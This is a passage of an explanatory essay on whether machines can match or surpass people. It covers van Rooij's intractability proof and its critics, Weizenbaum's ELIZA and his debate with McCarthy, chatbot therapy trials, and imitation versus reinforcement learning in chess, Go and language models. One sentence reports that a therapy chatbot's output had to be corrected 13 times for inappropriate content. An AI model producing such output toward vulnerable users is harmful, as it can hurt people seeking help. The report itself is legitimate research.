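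Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. This has already proved wrong in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that nobody had found before, so the proofs could not have been in their training material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a negotiation or a friendship. But that answer would limit their thesis to some kinds of work, and they state it for intelligence in general.

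### A theorem about learning from people

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues offer what the other critics lack, a theorem with a proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a humanlike machine from examples of human behaviour. They make the task as easy as they can:

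- Human thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a human does exist.
- Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program may take up at most K bits of storage.
- Her method needs only a modest chance of success, and the program only has to choose humanlike behaviour somewhat more often than random guessing would.

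Random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours humans might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and humans might show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat this rate by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this task is intractable. For small problems a method may exist, but the time it needs grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount of computing is enough. Their proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The puzzle supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does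 noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
4. If the program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, even after many attempts, then almost certainly none does.
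5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it carefully.

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the weak point is the second step. The puzzle's strings and labels are not human behaviour, so a method that learns well from human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle, and then step 4 doesn't work. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must succeed on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

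Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A class of problems can be intractable even if some of its members are easy. For example, Sudoku is intractable for grids of unlimited size, as far as anyone knows, but people regularly solve the 9-by-9 grids in newspapers.

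To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains the hard cases. One possible hard case is a person working through a cryptographic procedure with pencil and paper, since nobody can learn to predict the results from examples of inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that the examples might also include the person's intermediate steps, or a program for the same procedure, and either could make the learning easy.

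A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods' built-in biases towards some patterns over others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn easily from photographs because their structure suits photographs. Children learn to behave like humans within a few years, presumably because their brains start out suited to the task. Their success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that engineers can build a learner that does the same, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

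The criticism seems to refute the proof as published. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even a correct version of the theorem would address whether a machine can act like humans, not whether it can be more intelligent than they are. Its scoring credits Dr. Ingenia's program only for doing what people might do. If the program solved an open problem in mathematics with a correct proof that no human would have found, that answer would count as a failure.

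## What did Weizenbaum object to?

Weizenbaum was more concerned with the work people should refuse to give a program than with the abilities it could never have, which were the focus of Dreyfus and Searle. He came to this concern after writing ELIZA, a chatbot that seemed far more intelligent than it was. He built it at MIT in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations in English, and Jones and Bergen later included it in their experiment.

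### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

ELIZA took its rules from a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that he chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

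One of the paper's examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program handles it in four steps:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its list of keywords, and finds "you".
2. It applies a decomposition rule for that keyword, which looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
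3. It applies a reassembly rule, which puts the third piece into the gap in "What makes you think I … you".
4. It prints "What makes you think I hate you".

None of these steps depends on what "hate" means. If the user had typed "It seems that you glorp me", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I glorp you".

Weizenbaum also ranked the keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. He ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have someone specific in mind, and the program could ask who. When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had said earlier about "my mother" or "my job".

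### The reactions that alarmed him

Weizenbaum expected people to stop being impressed once he explained how the program worked. But his secretary, who had watched him write it for months, asked him to leave the room after only a few exchanges with it, according to a passage from his later book quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024). He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and treated it as a person.

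The secretary's request for privacy is weaker evidence than Weizenbaum thought. DOCTOR printed its conversations on paper, and the scholar Nick Montfort has compared such a record to a diary. People can want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary understands them, and the same may have been true of the secretary. But many later users did credit programs with understanding they lacked, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) finds that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 description of this effect also fits reactions to ChatGPT.

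Psychiatrists disturbed Weizenbaum more. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum for a time, wanted to develop automated therapy. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, and Colby argued that an artificial therapist available at any time would be better. In 1966, he and two colleagues suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must take part in a patient's experience to help, and he was shocked that a practising psychiatrist would replace this with technique alone.

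He had been interested in such illusions before ELIZA. In a 1962 article about a program that played five-in-a-row, he proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. Jeff Shrager, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, concludes that Weizenbaum was interested mainly in how people interpret programs, and had little to say about artificial intelligence itself. That conclusion fits Weizenbaum's early work better than his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which has a long chapter on machine intelligence.

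### An intelligence alien to human concerns

Weizenbaum began that chapter with the meaning of "intelligence." He compared it to motion, which physicists can describe only relative to something else. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat but moving fast relative to the track. Calling someone intelligent, he argued, similarly means little until we specify the area of thought and action. Von Neumann had said much the same about calling a computer good or bad.

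Weizenbaum thought that IQ tests had hidden this. He accepted that they measure something, but objected that they leave out intuition and wisdom. He also objected that they suggest intelligence can be measured on a single scale, independent of any setting. People who believe in such a scale will naturally ask when computers will pass us on it. He thought this question was confused, and would presumably have said the same of Legg and Hutter's formula.

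He then asked how people acquire their intelligence. Part of his answer concerned the body, which Dreyfus had also emphasised. Most people know how touching someone's hand will affect both of them. Weizenbaum argued that learning this requires at least having a hand, and that an organism without a human body can't know it in the same way. He also thought that people learn some things only because others have treated them as human beings, beginning with the parents on whom an infant depends for everything.

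Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might learn from its own experience, and he was willing to call this socialisation. But its body, needs and treatment by others would differ from a human's, so it would develop a different intelligence. He concluded that this intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

Weizenbaum applied the same reasoning to people. However intelligent and fair an American judge might be, he wrote, the judge could not properly sit in a Japanese family court. The judge could reach decisions, if only by tossing coins, but would lack the right basis for them. The comparison makes the argument more plausible because it doesn't require believing that either Americans or machines are stupid. But it also reveals a weakness, since an American who moved to Japan as a young adult and raised a family there might make a good family judge after thirty years. If experience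 can narrow the gap between cultures, Weizenbaum needs to explain why no amount of it could narrow the gap between machines and people enough.

The body is Weizenbaum's best candidate for the difference that matters between people and computers, but people's bodies differ too. A judge who was born without hands or has never had a child can still decide a custody case. Weizenbaum could reply that such a judge has been hungry, has depended on others and will die. That does distinguish the judge from any computer, but Weizenbaum doesn't show which of these experiences a good decision requires.

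The scope of Weizenbaum's claim also varies. Today in Science History quotes the book as saying that computer intelligence must be alien to "genuine human problems and concerns", without exception. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) limited this to "a certain range of human affairs". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because working out a safe dose of a drug is a genuine human problem, and a computer can do the arithmetic correctly without having had a human childhood.

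### Did he set an upper limit?

Weizenbaum argued that a machine's intelligence would differ in kind from a human's, however great it became. On page 210 of the book he wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. Earlier he had warned against claiming that computers can't do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it.

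Readers have disagreed from the start about what Weizenbaum objected to. The University of St Andrews' teaching notes, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, state that he attacked only some uses of artificial intelligence, not its possibility. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, likewise said the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. But John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", read it as a denial that computers could reason as powerfully as people.

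Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), a friend and colleague of Weizenbaum's, also emphasises what computers can't do. In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, he argues "in the spirit of Weizenbaum" that computers have no feelings, can't understand and create nothing fundamentally new. This reading has some basis in Weizenbaum's later lectures on where meaning comes from. But Fuchs-Kittowski also recalls that Weizenbaum was less interested in the limits of AI than in whether people should do everything that AI makes possible.

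Weizenbaum's remarks on poetry show how the two readings arose. He saw no reason why a computer shouldn't make another beautiful poem out of many good ones, but he said that a poet, unlike a computer, wants to tell us something. Quoted alone, the first remark can suggest that he thought machines could write well, and the second that he thought they could not be poets.

Weizenbaum's moral objection is easy to mistake for a factual one, because his book also makes claims about what machines lack. He wrote that no computer could confront human problems "in human terms". On that view, a machine will do badly at any job that requires those terms. He could therefore believe that intelligence has no upper limit and still expect machines to fail at some human work. Whether they fail is a factual question, and he didn't want to wait for the answer before addressing the moral one.

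In a conversation from around 1998, published in Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum called debates about technical feasibility a "losing game". He expected superior machines only in the distant future, if ever. But he thought it was nonsense for people to take pride in whatever computers couldn't yet do, because this made the machine the measure of human dignity. Anyone who had based human worth on chess would have lost that basis in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion.

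### Deciding and choosing

The book's moral claim is that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them. McCarthy had asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, some of them correct, but he wrote that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

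He contrasted deciding with choosing to explain part of what he meant. Terry Winograd had written a program at MIT that moved simulated blocks and could answer questions about what it had done. If asked why it had cleared a block, it might answer that it needed to put a pyramid there. Weizenbaum argued that if the questions continue, every answer leads back to a branch in the program, and the last answer is "Because you told me to". A human act may involve just as many calculations, but he thought the reasons for an authentically human act end with "Because I chose to".

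Under this distinction, people can also decide without choosing. Weizenbaum had been reading the writer Studs Terkel's interviews with American workers, many of whom described themselves as robots or machines. He thought these workers made decisions all day but hardly ever made choices. An official who refuses a claim because the rules require it, and takes no further responsibility, is also deciding in this sense.

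*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a summary that dusan (2010) posted on the digital archive Monoskop, treats the difference between deciding and choosing as one of method. Deciding is calculation, while choosing draws on judgement, which can weigh emotions and compare unlike things without turning them into numbers. Weizenbaum's book, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, also makes this distinction. But if the difference were only one of method, a machine with better methods might remove it. The passage about "Because I chose to" concerns who takes responsibility for the act.

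Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is unsatisfactory as an account of good judgement. A mother who loses custody of her child is owed better reasons than "because I chose to", and a machine might give fuller ones than a tired judge. The distinction works better as an account of responsibility, because when a judge has no further reasons to give, there is still a person who accepted those reasons and can be blamed. This matters more when a machine learns. "Because you told me to" would not quite explain the moves of Samuel's checkers program, since Samuel never supplied its weights, but it doesn't follow that the program chose them in Weizenbaum's sense.

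### McCarthy, Kuipers and Weizenbaum's reply

McCarthy reviewed the book in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He called it moralistic and incoherent, and complained that Weizenbaum's views were hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy agreed that computers shouldn't do what nobody should do, but he saw nothing wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. He thought computer science was not yet advanced enough to provide it. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to old religious objections to dissecting the human body, and wrote that even the popes had eventually accepted that a doctor could treat the body as a machine and still regard it as the temple of the soul.

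Weizenbaum replied that some cures do too much harm. Prefrontal lobotomy, which cut connections in the brain, also "cured" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects. He had noticed something similar in surgeons, who need emotional distance to cut into a living person but can end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as something to cut and sew. He did not think a treatment that taught patients to see themselves that way could fully count as a cure.

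This answers McCarthy's principle, because a treatment can remove a symptom and still do harm, but it doesn't show that computer therapy does this harm. The comparison with surgery even counts against Weizenbaum's objection, since he accepted that patients should have surgery despite the danger he described. McCarthy would presumably have asked for evidence of harm, which nobody had in 1976.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, thought the harsh and sometimes shrill accusations in Weizenbaum's book obscured important concerns. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Kuipers (1976) tried to restate those concerns more calmly. He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and thought it made computers unsuitable as judges or psychiatrists. He considered this a technical judgement rather than a moral one,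 because social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture people in those roles must share with their clients.

Kuipers's version is clearer, but it gives up the part Weizenbaum cared about most. If a computer is unsuitable because it shares too little culture with its clients, it becomes suitable once it shares enough, and Weizenbaum wanted an objection that would still hold then. Kuipers did preserve one of Weizenbaum's concerns in a form that would still hold. He argued that until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human must be responsible for anything a machine does.

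Much of the rest of the exchange was about politics and science. McCarthy attributed the book's positions to the "new left", and Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "commies". McCarthy challenged him to name a way of gaining knowledge other than science. Weizenbaum replied by asking how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his.

They also disagreed about speech recognition, which Weizenbaum opposed because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping and the US military to use it for automated battlefields. The book advises against technology with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless it meets a need that nothing else can meet. Speech recognition now also provides live captions for deaf people, which such a rule could easily have prevented.

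### Would the argument survive a better judge?

Suppose a family court lets a machine decide some custody cases. Ten years later, a panel of parents, grown-up children and retired judges reviews 100 of the machine's decisions and 100 by human judges, without knowing which are which. The panel considers 90 of the machine's decisions right, and 75 of the human judges'. By human standards, the machine has then made better decisions. How much of Weizenbaum's argument still holds depends on which of his reasons we consider.

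One of Weizenbaum's reasons no longer applies. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes his line about tasks that demand wisdom. He argued that since we do not now have any way to make computers wise, we ought not now to give them such tasks. The repeated "now" limits this objection to the time when computers could not be made wise. If the panel's approval is a fair sign of wisdom, the machine has met his condition. A critic who rejects that sign has to propose a better one.

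Weizenbaum's remark about unacceptable bases is only partly right. The panel approved the results, but a machine could reach good results by using facts that no court should consider, such as the parents' religion. If the panel would also accept the machine's reasons, the only remaining objection would be that they came from something without a human life. That would rule out the machine whatever it said, so it seems to restate the conclusion rather than argue for it.

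Accountability is a stronger reason. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) warned that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, people have no basis for challenging it. However accurate the machine is, a mother who believes her case is one of the ten mistakes still needs someone who can hear her and change the decision. A human appeal court might meet that need, if its judges understood the case well enough to overrule the machine and did not simply sign what it produced.

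The danger to people's view of themselves also doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy. Even someone who expects a fairer decision from a machine may feel that other people owe them a hearing. This is a serious reason to keep human judges, but we have to weigh it against the 15 extra families in every 100 that the machine would serve better. Weizenbaum considered the harm of machine therapy to human culture too great to accept, but he gave no way to estimate it. His moral argument is still a strong reason for caution where people owe each other attention and answers. It doesn't justify a ban regardless of how well machines perform, and it has little force for work such as checking a proof, where nobody needs a hearing.

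### People who confide in chatbots

Recent writers have returned to the book because of ChatGPT. The New Republic's article begins with a head of safety at OpenAI who in 2023 described an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Berry draws on Weizenbaum to argue for limits on what people ask computers to do, and thinks that programs that hide how they work may weaken people's habit of reasoning. Unlike ELIZA, programs like ChatGPT can follow a long story and give specific advice. Users may be getting real help, so the secretary's wish for privacy is no longer the main puzzle.

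Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested this directly in a trial of a chatbot called Therabot, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among chatbot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in those with depression and 31 per cent in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in the eating-disorder group. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists.

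These results count against Weizenbaum's belief that such a system could not cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word, at least if one accepts symptom scales as the measure. They support Colby more directly, because the people on the waiting list resemble his hospital patients who hardly ever saw a therapist. The trial doesn't show that the program was as good as a human therapist, since nobody in it was treated by one. Staff also monitored the trial and had to contact participants 15 times about safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the program had written.

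Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied ordinary chatbot use, also in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, loneliness may have led people to use it more, or both.

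Neither experiment measured the harm that Weizenbaum described to McCarthy. A depression scale doesn't cover whether patients have come to see themselves as objects, and a patient could begin to do so while feeling much better. In a longer trial, researchers could ask patients about this and compare their answers with those of patients who had spent the same months talking to a person.

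## Can a machine that learns from people surpass them?

ChatGPT and other language models learned to write by imitating people. In the main phase of training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and a training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the word the human author chose more probable. A model that imitated its sources perfectly would get the best possible score. This suggests the objection that a machine that learns from people can at best equal them, because a perfect imitation of human work is only as good as human work.

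### The imitation ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this objection in *Transcendence*. Suppose three experts answer the same questions and get 50, 60 and 70 per cent of them right. A model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the three experts together give it. On average it gets 60 per cent right, the mean of their scores. A mean can't exceed the highest score in it, so the model's average score can't beat the best expert's.

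The proof depends on the model giving answers in the same proportions as its sources. A model that always picks the most common answer can do better. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
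- All five are right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

These add up to 0.683, so the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such experts, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The gain from voting disappears if the experts all make the same mistakes. If five people learned from one faulty textbook and always give the same answer, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and so is the majority. A widespread misconception can make the majority less reliable than a single expert. If each expert has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2 per cent.

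### A chess model that beat its teachers

Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words, makes it favour the most common answer. Suppose that in a chess position 45 per cent of players find the best move and the rest are split among several blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 45 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays that move almost every time, even though most of the players it learned from got it wrong.

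Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game, without the board, the players' ratings or the rules. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The researchers counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

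At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A player with that rating should score more than 90 per cent against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat its cap by as much. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

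The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, at least in positions common enough to compare. Voting won't supply chess knowledge that the whole group lacks. They also said their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

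### Combining what different people know

People also know different things, and a model can benefit from this without any voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the sources it imitates. The paper tests each with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

The effect in the chess experiment is called skill denoising. The researchers simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. This worked because, on a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

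Skill selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write more about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates writing about law mostly imitates lawyers. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Skill selection probably explains much of the breadth of today's chatbots. Such a model can answer more questions than any one of its sources could, but it doesn't surpass humanity, because somebody already knew each answer.

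Skill generalization produces answers that none of the sources had. One expert might know which town a singer was born in, and another which river runs through that town. The researchers asked the model which river runs through the singer's birthplace. It answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60 per cent right. This is an advance on each expert alone, though two experts talking to each other could also have found the answer. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

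A learner can even surpass a single teacher. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), the teacher and student are both language models that carry out simulated household tasks. The student acts, and training moves its choices towards the teacher's. In one task, the student had to go to a microwave and then give the command to heat an apple. Before training, it tended to give the command but hardly ever went to the microwave first, while the teacher tended to go to the microwave but not give the command. The student learned the first step faster than it lost the second, and so completed the task. At their best, two students solved 57.4 per cent of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, and still solved more than 93 per cent of those the teachers usually completed.

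### Learning from results in board games

All these methods start from answers the sources already have, at least in pieces. A machine that learns from results can find answers nobody has given it. Ashby argued this in his account of selection, and Samuel's checkers program showed it on a small scale.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from human games. In October 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and random play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training went as follows:

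1. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone.
2. The program played both sides of the game to the end, choosing moves that the search favoured.
3. The training procedure adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
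4. The improved network then guided a better search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a similar network to imitate expert human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This comparison is a very direct test of whether imitating people limits how well a machine can play.

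In December 2017 the same group applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. Their new program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee in eight. The short times are a little misleading, because about 5,000 specialised chips were playing the training games. The fully trained program then played three matches of 100 games:

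| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Critics objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings. In a later match of 1,000 games under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Since Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player, these programs surpassed their makers and everyone else who had ever played.

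### Rewarding language models for right answers

A program can also check the answers to many mathematical problems, or run code to see whether it works, and researchers use such checks to train language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this method with the older one of training a reward model on human preferences, and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that made the newer method central.

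In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The right attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.7 for a right attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model can therefore improve only on problems it already solves sometimes, or on those where what it learns from other problems helps.

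*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compares this method with imitation on the same programming problems. Imitating the solutions of three stronger AI systems lowered a coding model's score on competition problems from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. Learning from test results instead raised it to 7.4 per cent, after a peak of 8.8 per cent. The evidence is thin, because the percentages fit a test of 68 problems, in which case each change amounts to only one or two problems.

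### Does this training add new ability?

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so it clearly acquired its ability through training. A language model starts reinforcement training with everything it has learned from human text, and researchers disagree about whether rewards add anything to that.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the main case that reinforcement learning doesn't give language models new reasoning abilities. They compared models before and after this training, letting each make many attempts at every problem. On one set of competition problems, training raised the share that a model solved on a single attempt from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Given many attempts at 30 problems from an American school mathematics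 competition, the model solved 23 before training and 19 after, all of which it had also solved before.

A hypothetical example shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose an untrained model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Training raises its chance on the first problem to 60 per cent and lowers its chance on the second to zero, so its average success rate on one attempt rises from 1 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never the second.

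Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On a set of school problems, an untrained model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. Yue and colleagues suggest that language offers far more possible moves than Go. Text far from what the model usually produces is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps the model close to what it could already do.

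Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic puzzles in which invented symbols stand for numbers. A model can solve these by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. The researchers taught each model one or both methods, then trained it with rewards on harder puzzles. Models taught only one method ended at about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy. Those taught both learned which method suited which puzzle and passed 95 per cent, but no model invented a method it had not seen.

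On the other side, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that better use of old skills can amount to new ability. If a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it solves a five-step problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

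With five steps, whether the ability is new depends on how many attempts we allow, because a model with a 0.24 per cent chance would probably succeed within 1,000. The argument is much stronger for longer problems. At 30 per cent a step, a twenty-step problem takes about 29 billion attempts on average. At 90 per cent a step, it takes about eight. Nobody will make 29 billion attempts at each problem, so for practical purposes the 90 per cent model can do something the 30 per cent model can't.

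Experiments have given mixed results on how readily models combine skills they learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models usually failed at problems that needed two mathematical skills, even after mastering each one, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks helps with single skills more than practice on single skills helps with combined tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that models do learn new skills by composing old ones.

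Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) observed this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 36 as (5 + 7) × 3. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they had not seen in training.

The two sides may have been studying different kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. The models first learned from problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, training with rewards improved accuracy on single attempts but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, which matches Yue's results. On longer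 problems, training with rewards on 11 to 14 operations raised that share by up to 42 percentage points. Rewards added ability when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already solve, but not when they were too easy or too hard.

This is the most convincing account so far, though it is based on models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. It also suggests how a model might improve a great deal in small steps. Once it has learned to solve problems of 14 operations, it can learn to solve slightly longer ones.

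A more recent experiment shows how small the changes can be. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model solve 120 competition problems, but used its trained counterpart's choice wherever the two models preferred different next words. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the text, but raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Starting the untrained model's solutions with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model also uses often, by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so the benefit depends on when the model stops to check.

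With 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, but the mixture solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the untrained model was not quite statistically significant. Even so, the result suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than you would expect from its own score after many attempts.

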